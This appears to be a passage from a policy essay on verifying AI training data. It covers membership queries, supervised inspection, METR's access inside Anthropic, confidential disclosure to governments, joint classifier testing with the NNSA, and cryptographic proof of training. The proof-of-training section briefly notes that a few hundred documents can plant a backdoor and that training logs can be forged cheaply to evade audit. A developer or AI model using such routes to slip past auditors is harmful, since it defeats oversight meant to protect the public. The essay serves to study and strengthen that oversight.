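To support membership queries, a developer builds a searchable index of its corpus and says whether a given document is in it. In 2022, the website Have I Been Trained began letting artists search LAION-5B, the public image dataset. Developers of the leading closed models do not appear to offer anything similar. Shen and colleagues note that whether a query is feasible depends on how long and distinctive the text is, and that a developer could also allow searches by phrase or accept near matches.

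Suppose a researcher has a list of 500 hazardous papers. If 400 of them were in the developer's raw crawl and 20 were in the final corpus, the developer's cleaning let through 5% of the papers collected. The researcher needs both numbers because a paper missing from the final corpus may never have been crawled.

Unlimited queries would reveal much of the secret. A rival could submit every address in Common Crawl and reconstruct the list of pages, and an attacker could learn which planted pages had passed the filter. A developer could reduce this risk by accepting queries only from approved researchers and giving them only totals, such as "20 of your 500".

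An overlap report does the same for a whole safety test. Testers who don't want to show the developer their questions could send a hash of each run of 13 words instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to a long text they don't have. The developer would hash its own corpus the same way and count the matches, so it could read only the test passages it already had. Like other exact searches, this would miss paraphrases.

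Outsiders still have to trust the developer's answers, although they can test a few of them. A researcher could generate 1,000 random strings of text, put one on many web pages and keep the other 999 private. A model released later that had not trained on the published string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. The private strings serve as comparable text that was definitely not in the corpus, which is usually hard to find. The test works only if the published string appeared in the training data often enough for the model to memorize it and the company reveals the model's probabilities.

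### Reading the corpus under supervision

Copyright plaintiffs have come closest to inspecting a leading AI company's training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors suing it examine its training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. A safety researcher could use the same arrangement to read documents that a filter for weapons-related material removed and look for any it removed by mistake.

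A supervised researcher could also choose which documents to sample. A random 10,000 from the whole corpus would reveal little about rare hazards, but a filter's mistakes are probably most common just below its cut-off, so the researcher could sample there. If 10 million documents fell in that range and a random 10,000 of them contained nothing hazardous, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3,000 hazardous documents remained in it. The sample would miss any hazardous text that the filter had scored below that range.

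Plaintiffs' experts are independent of the developer, and the developer's own experts can check their work. But the public sees the results only if someone files them in court and the judge leaves them unsealed. The company also runs the computers the experts use, which is how OpenAI engineers came to erase some of The New York Times's search results.

Plaintiffs get this access because a court can order it, but safety researchers usually have no grounds to sue. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A platform can object that the data is a trade secret, but it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. The EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to inspect a training corpus.

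### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has voluntarily gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, outside evaluators would see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

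METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main test of this idea so far. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

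METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which the company said could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future research.

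The redactions matter because the public evidence supports several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. In the main public analysis, their scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Readers cannot see why METR settled on about two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

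The access still revealed something outsiders could not have learned on their own. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Inspectors can therefore correct a public statement without publishing the confidential information behind it.

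METR's assessment is a precedent for inspecting training data, but it does not appear to have covered the data itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, computing power, internal scores, forecasts and interviews. The list does not mention the corpus or its filters. A team with comparable access to the corpus and its filters could sample a weapons filter's mistakes and publish an error rate. Anthropic's reason for redacting research methods would hardly apply to that number.

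### How independent is an invited inspector?

METR says it is funded by donations, although AI companies supply model access and free usage. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the person's work.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

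The terms of access have improved, but unevenly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under an agreement that gave them no veto over the final report. But each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved the release of its information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment.

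METR does publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's control over the review before publication is a harder problem. Anthropic could decline individual requests in the November assessment, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

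Other evaluators could repeat the work only if Anthropic gave them access too. METR (2026) explains that even its own staff learn the most sensitive facts about unreleased models only if they are directly involved in the research, and that those researchers use codenames. Such rules make companies more willing to share, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can catch a mistake. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, about six weeks before METR's November report.

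### Telling a government in confidence

Unlike a nonprofit, a government can require developers to provide information. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can ask developers of general-purpose models for technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. They could learn much more from this documentation than from the public summary, if they have the staff to interpret it.

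In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers describe their pretraining data before a large run starts. They could say, for instance, how much biological sequence data it contains and how they protect it from poisoning. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details they could not publish, "as appropriate". Belfield also cited reporting rules under a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

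A government could check some of these statements against each other. The number of operations used in training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed (C ≈ 6ND), so a model with 32 billion parameters that took 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations to train must have processed about 5.5 trillion tokens. If the developer reported 3 trillion, the government could ask it to explain the discrepancy. But the check covers only the amount of text, counting repeats, and can't detect whether the corpus contains hazardous documents.

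The redacted METR report has already led to a dispute over confidential disclosure. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026, saying the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something was no reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

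Byrne's distinction is sound in principle, but a company has to trust the recipient to keep the secret. A government may also want to stay quiet about a bad result, for reasons such as national security or keeping the company in the country.

### Testing without sharing secrets

A company and an agency can test a system together even when neither is allowed to share its information with the other. In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier flags conversations in which someone may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. The agency could not share classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

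NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company could lawfully see it, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, which it generated from the agency's examples. The agency confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

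The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, since

(100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73.

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Flagging none of 80 is consistent with a false alarm rate of almost 4%. On real conversations, the classifier raised false alarms, for example when people discussed news from the Middle East. Anthropic reports that reviewing related conversations together corrected these.

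A developer and an agency could test a pretraining filter in the same way. The agency would write or approve artificial documents, and the developer would report how many the filter caught. But in Anthropic's filtering experiment, the classifier that scored best on artificial documents failed when the company added it to a real filter, so the two sides would also need a supervised sample of real web pages.

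The agency is a more independent judge than a company's own staff, although it helped design the tool it was testing. Nobody else can repeat the test without the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so they could at least run similar tests with the agency.

### Running an outsider's experiment

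A developer can also run an experiment that an outsider designed, such as a paired comparison of small models trained on its private corpus. OpenAI did something close to this when it trained a private model on the public documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs, but it chose the tests itself.

Social media research provides a fuller trial of this kind of access. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers, while Meta staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta still controlled the information the academics needed to decide what to ask. Other researchers later found that Meta had temporarily changed how Facebook ranked news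 during one of the experiments, which may have affected its results.

An AI developer could similarly choose an unusually clean sample of its corpus, or run the experiment several times and report the run it liked best. If a data change has no real effect, each run still has a 5% chance of producing an apparently significant improvement. With five runs, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

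The outsider could prevent much of this by fixing the number of runs, the sampling method and the measurements beforehand, and getting a written promise that every result will be published. Other companies could then run the same design on their own data, which would test the finding better than a second run at the first company.

### Proving what a model trained on

All these arrangements leave open whether the data an inspector sees is the data the model was trained on. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A developer would compute a hash of every document, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. Publishing this final hash commits the developer to that corpus, because changing any document would change the hash. The developer could later prove that a document was in a corpus of n documents by supplying about log₂ n hashes. For the 3.87 billion documents in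 Olmo 3's final mixture, that is 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers show that training used this corpus by keeping a log of checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier reruns some stretches of training and checks whether the parameters come out nearly the same. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a test that needs less computation, which relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it.

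If a run has n stretches, the developer lied about m of them and the verifier reruns k at random, the chance of choosing at least one false stretch is about

1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ.

If a training run is divided into 1,000 stretches and the logs for ten are false, rerunning 100 stretches at random gives a 65% chance of catching at least one false log. Rerunning that many would cost about $195,000 for Olmo 3's larger model. If only one stretch has a false log, the chance of catching it falls to 10%, and a single stretch would easily hold the 250 documents needed to plant a backdoor. Researchers have also forged logs of the kind Jia's team proposed for less than the cost of honest training.

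The verifier has to see the training text for the parts of training it reruns, so a company would allow this only for an auditor it trusted. A zero-knowledge proof, which anyone could check, would remove that need by showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. But in 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Olmo 3's larger model has 3,200 times as many parameters and processes far more data in each step.

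Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used. Someone would still have to read the data to find out whether it was hazardous.

| Arrangement | Is the inspector independent? | Can others repeat the check? | Can bad results come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership queries and overlap reports | No, the developer answers | They can ask again but not verify the answer | Yes for queries, while the developer decides whether to publish an overlap report |
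| Supervised inspection in a lawsuit | Yes | The other side's experts can | Only if filed and unsealed |
| Employee-level access | Partly, because the company can end it | Only with the company's permission | Yes, though the company may redact the evidence |
| Confidential reports to governments | Usually, if officials have the skills | Another agency could, with similar powers | At the government's discretion |
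| Joint testing with artificial prompts | Partly, if the agency helped build the tool | Only the parties can | Depends on their agreement |
| Experiments run for outsiders | Only in the design | Other developers can, on their own data | Only if promised in advance |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Not needed | Yes, by anyone with the proof | The developer can decline to produce one |

### What medicines regulators do differently

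Drug regulators have inspected commercial secrets for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial data, including records of individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the company's analysis. The FDA keeps much of the data confidential but publishes reviews of drugs it approves.

Those reviews have let outsiders detect misleading research. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's assessments of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials looked positive in the journals. The European Medicines Agency has gone further and released many companies' trial reports. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that such reports should be presumed confidential.

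An AI regulator could copy drug regulators' practice of publishing their own reviews of data they are not allowed to release. Most other parts of the drug system would be harder to copy. A drug company that refuses to hand over data cannot sell its product, because the regulator must approve it first. No AI developer in the United States or the EU needs comparable approval before it releases a general-purpose model.

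Trial data is also much easier to check than training data. The company states in advance what the trial will measure, and a statistician can reanalyse a few thousand patients' results in an ordinary office. A training corpus has billions of documents and no agreed measure of safety, and repeating the experiment means training the model again.

Drug companies also lose less than AI developers would when others see their data. Patents usually protect the drug itself, and for several years the law stops generic manufacturers from relying on the original company's trials to win approval. An AI developer whose data recipe leaked from a regulator would have no such protection, unless legislators created something like the exclusive right that Mattioli considered.
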